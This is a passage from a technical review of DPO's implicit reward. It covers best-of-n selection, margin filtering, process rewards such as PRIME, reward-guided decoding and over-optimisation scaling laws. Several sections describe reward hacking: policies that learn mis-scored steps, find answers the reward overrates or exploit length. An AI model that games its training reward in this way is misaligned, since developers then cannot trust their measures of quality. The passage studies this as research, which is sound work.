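In best-of-n selection, the model generates n answers and the user sees the one with the highest reward. A small loss of reward accuracy can make the selected answer much worse, because the highest-scoring answer tends to be one whose score is too high.

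If an answer's true quality and its reward follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, the reward orders a random pair correctly with probability ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π, and the highest-reward answer of 16 is on average 1.77ρ standard deviations better than a random one. Lin and colleagues' out-of-distribution averages of 66.3% for the explicit model and 63.5% for the implicit reward would then correspond to gains of roughly 0.87 and 0.73 standard deviations, so a 3-point drop in accuracy reduces the gain by about a sixth. Swamy and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both found that explicit models chose better answers in practice.

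Filtering by reward margin keeps the preference pairs whose margin exceeds a threshold, on the theory that pairs with small margins are ambiguous or mislabelled. A fixed threshold works only if a margin of 1 means the same thing on every prompt. Chen, Liu and colleagues mention that researchers have also used implicit rewards to choose which pairs to send to annotators.

A small implicit reward margin is doubtful evidence of a bad label, because the implicit reward adds up contributions from all tokens. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of each token in the preferred answers by 0.05 and left the rejected answers unchanged. At β = 0.1, the margin is 0.2 for a preferred answer of 40 tokens and 2 for one of 400 tokens. A threshold of 1 would then discard the pair with the short answer and keep the pair with the long one, although nothing suggests that the short pair has a worse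 label. Dividing by length would fix this example, but it could give too much weight to short answers elsewhere.

### Credit for individual tokens

The implicit reward is a sum of per-token log-ratios, so it can also score parts of an answer. If the three steps of a mathematical solution score +0.3, −0.5 and +0.1, the total is −0.1, and the second step is the most likely to contain a mistake. Models that score steps are called process reward models, and training one usually requires a label for every step.

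Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, show that a log-ratio reward gives scores for individual steps even when it is trained only on labels for whole answers. This also holds for losses other than DPO's. On MATH, a set of competition problems, models trained with several of these losses beat the existing process reward models they were compared with, and took far fewer resources to develop. Adding more answers per problem helped more than adding more problems, and adding step labels brought no improvement.

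Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, use these token scores in reinforcement learning. Their method, PRIME, starts with three copies of one language model. One copy is the policy, which writes the answers, one becomes the reward model, and one stays fixed as the reference. In each step, the policy answers a batch of problems, and a program checks the final answers or runs the code against tests. The reward model then trains on the results with the loss

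−log σ(r(x, y)) if the answer is correct, and −log(1 − σ(r(x, y))) if it is not

Finally, the policy learns from a combination of the token scores and the verified result.

PRIME's training signal is verified correctness rather than preferences, so its success shows that a log-ratio is a useful form for a reward, but not that DPO learns people's preferences well. Even when answers are labelled individually, the normalisation described earlier prevents the log-ratio from being positive for every answer to a problem, including an easy problem whose answers are all correct. PRIME partly avoids this difficulty by dropping problems that are too easy or too hard for the policy, and by subtracting from each answer's score the average score of the other answers to the same problem.

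The experiments used a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that the researchers had first fine-tuned on worked solutions. The table gives average scores on seven benchmarks of mathematics and programming:

| Training | Steps | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0 | 28.8% |
| Reinforcement learning with verified results only | 240 | 36.9% |
| PRIME | 240 | 41.0% |
| PRIME | 592 | 43.9% |

PRIME needed only 40% as many steps as the method without token scores to reach the same training reward. Each step took about 28% longer, so PRIME took roughly half the time overall. The token scores also improved three other reinforcement learning algorithms.

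Later work has had to deal with errors in step scores. The usual approach judges a step by adding up the rewards of all later steps, so the errors add up too, and the policy can learn to produce steps that receive high scores by mistake. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) describes PURE, which tries to limit this by transforming the step rewards before using them. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) lists other methods that, like PRIME, don't need step labels to be supplied, though not all of them use a log-ratio. One of these, FreePRM, derives provisional step labels from whether the final answer is correct.

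### Guiding the next token

Token scores can also steer a model while it writes. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) uses them to train a strong model on text from a weaker one. The weak model exists in two versions, before and after DPO. At each position, the method picks the next token with a probability proportional to

π(token)/π_ref(token)^(1−α)

where α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 1 this is ordinary sampling from the DPO-trained model, and at α = 0 it depends only on the implicit reward of the token.

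Following the implicit reward alone can favor absurd tokens. Suppose DPO raised the probability of a sensible token from 0.5 to 0.6 and that of an absurd one from 0.001 to 0.002. The ratios are 1.2 and 2, so at α = 0 the absurd token is more likely. At α = 0.5 the values are 0.85 and 0.06, so the sensible token is far more likely. The method also excludes any token whose probability under the DPO-trained model is far below that of the most likely token.

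The researchers also scored the resulting answers with an explicit reward. Lowering α steadily raised the implicit reward, as intended. The explicit reward rose sharply until α fell to about 0.5 and then levelled off, so below that value a higher implicit reward no longer meant a better answer.

The strong models first trained on these answers and then went through DPO, with the weak model's answers as the preferred ones and their own as the rejected ones. The scores are averages over AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard:

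| Training of the strong model | Qwen2.5-7B, taught by a 3B model | Llama-3-8B, taught by a 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 26.5% |
| Ordinary answers from the DPO-trained weak model | 35.9% | 27.2% |
| Answers guided by the implicit reward | 48.0% | 36.7% |
| Guided answers, then DPO | 52.7% | 41.6% |

The second and third rows differ only in how the weak model chose its tokens, so the 10 to 12 point gap between them is good evidence that the implicit reward provides useful guidance. The gains were larger when the weak and strong models were closer in size. Scores on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by less than 1 point after the full procedure.

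Guidance is less demanding than labelling in one respect, because the reward only has to indicate which changes would improve on the weak model's current behaviour. Labelling requires it to compare finished answers that may differ in many ways.

### Small margins and reinforcement learning

Developers could also use the implicit reward of a DPO-trained model as the reward in RLHF. Razin and colleagues found a possible disadvantage in the size of its margins. They measured the margin as the absolute difference between the rewards of the two answers in each pair, regardless of which was preferred, and divided it by the standard deviation of the rewards on the same test set. Dividing removes the effect of the reward's scale, and therefore of β.

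| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | In distribution | 1.01 | 0.81 |
| UltraFeedback | Token-level shift | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| UltraFeedback | Domain shift | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| RewardMATH | In distribution | 1.60 | 1.38 |
| RewardMATH | Token-level shift | 1.67 | 1.04 |
| RewardMATH | Domain shift | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Small margins slow learning under policy-gradient methods, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models. These methods raise the probability of answers that score above the average for their prompt and lower the probability of answers that score below it, in proportion to the difference. When all the answers to a prompt score about the same, the model barely changes. The variance of the reward over a prompt's answers is half the average squared margin between two random answers, so small margins mean low variance. Razin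 and colleagues cite their earlier proofs that low variance makes the objective nearly flat.

The normalised figures also suggest that, in distribution, about half of the implicit reward's variance lies between prompts, compared with about a fifth of the explicit reward's. A model can't learn which answer to give from differences between prompts. These estimates assume that rewards are normally distributed, in which case the average would be 1.13 if rewards didn't differ systematically between prompts. The in-distribution averages were 1.01 for the explicit reward and 0.81 for the implicit reward. The estimates are rough because the two answers in an UltraFeedback pair aren't a random sample.

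A larger margin helps only if the reward model scores the better answer higher. After training on UltraFeedback, the explicit model had larger margins than the implicit reward on mathematics and code but was 10 points less accurate, so reinforcement learning with it might teach the wrong preferences faster. Some algorithms, such as GRPO, also rescale the rewards separately for each prompt, which would remove much of the implicit reward's disadvantage. Without rescaling, the implicit reward's smaller margins make slower learning likely, but they don't show how much slower it would be.

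### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation occurs when a model keeps improving on the measure it is trained on while its answers get worse. In RLHF, this usually happens because the policy finds unfamiliar answers that the reward model overrates. DPO has no separate reward model and doesn't sample answers during training, so one might expect it to avoid over-optimisation.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that it isn't. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β and three objectives: DPO, IPO and SLiC, which stops widening a margin once it reaches a fixed size. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

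For all three objectives, the win rate first rose and then fell as the model moved away from the reference model. Many runs of the largest model reached their best result after a quarter of one pass over the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately. IPO was the least affected, with little or no decline at 6.9 billion parameters.

A formula from earlier research on RLHF describes these curves well:

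R(d) = d(a − b log d), where d = √KL(π ‖ π_ref)

R is the quality of the answers, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. Under the formula, R peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and falls back to zero at e times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times as large. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the exact shape remains uncertain.

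The true reward rises at first because the reward used in training is correlated with it. If that correlation is ρ and training moves the model a small distance from the reference model, the true reward rises by about ρs√(2·KL), where s is the standard deviation of the true reward over the reference model's answers. A more accurate reward therefore yields more improvement for the same distance. The true reward falls later, when the correlation no longer holds on the answers that training has made likely.

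Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues attribute DPO's problem to how little the training pairs constrain the model, as in Fisch and colleagues' example of the unseen answer. Length is one feature that models exploit. The implicit reward followed answer length most closely in the smallest model and in models held close to the reference model. A length penalty during training changed the curves but didn't prevent the decline.

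The usual training statistics don't show when a model starts getting worse. For DPO and SLiC, the implicit reward's accuracy and the loss both had little or no correlation with the win rate. IPO showed a weak correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. A falling implicit reward for the preferred answers isn't a reliable sign of this either, because the win rate at first improved as that reward fell. Developers therefore have to judge answers from several checkpoints to decide when to stop training.

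Later work has tried to better control how far the model moves from the reference model. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) adapts the strength of the penalty during training. Its method had higher peak performance than DPO, and performed better at a given KL divergence than a method that updates the reference model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) studies theoretically how far a model should move when its reward comes from a limited number of comparisons, since that number affects both the height of the curve and where it peaks.

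Another remedy is to update the reward as the policy changes. Cui and colleagues compared PRIME's reward model, which keeps learning from the policy's latest answers, with one they trained in advance on 500,000 additional answers and then froze. The frozen model was more accurate at first, but its accuracy fell as the policy changed, while that of PRIME's model rose. Updating requires new labels, which a program can supply for mathematics and code, but which have to come from people or another reward for most chat.
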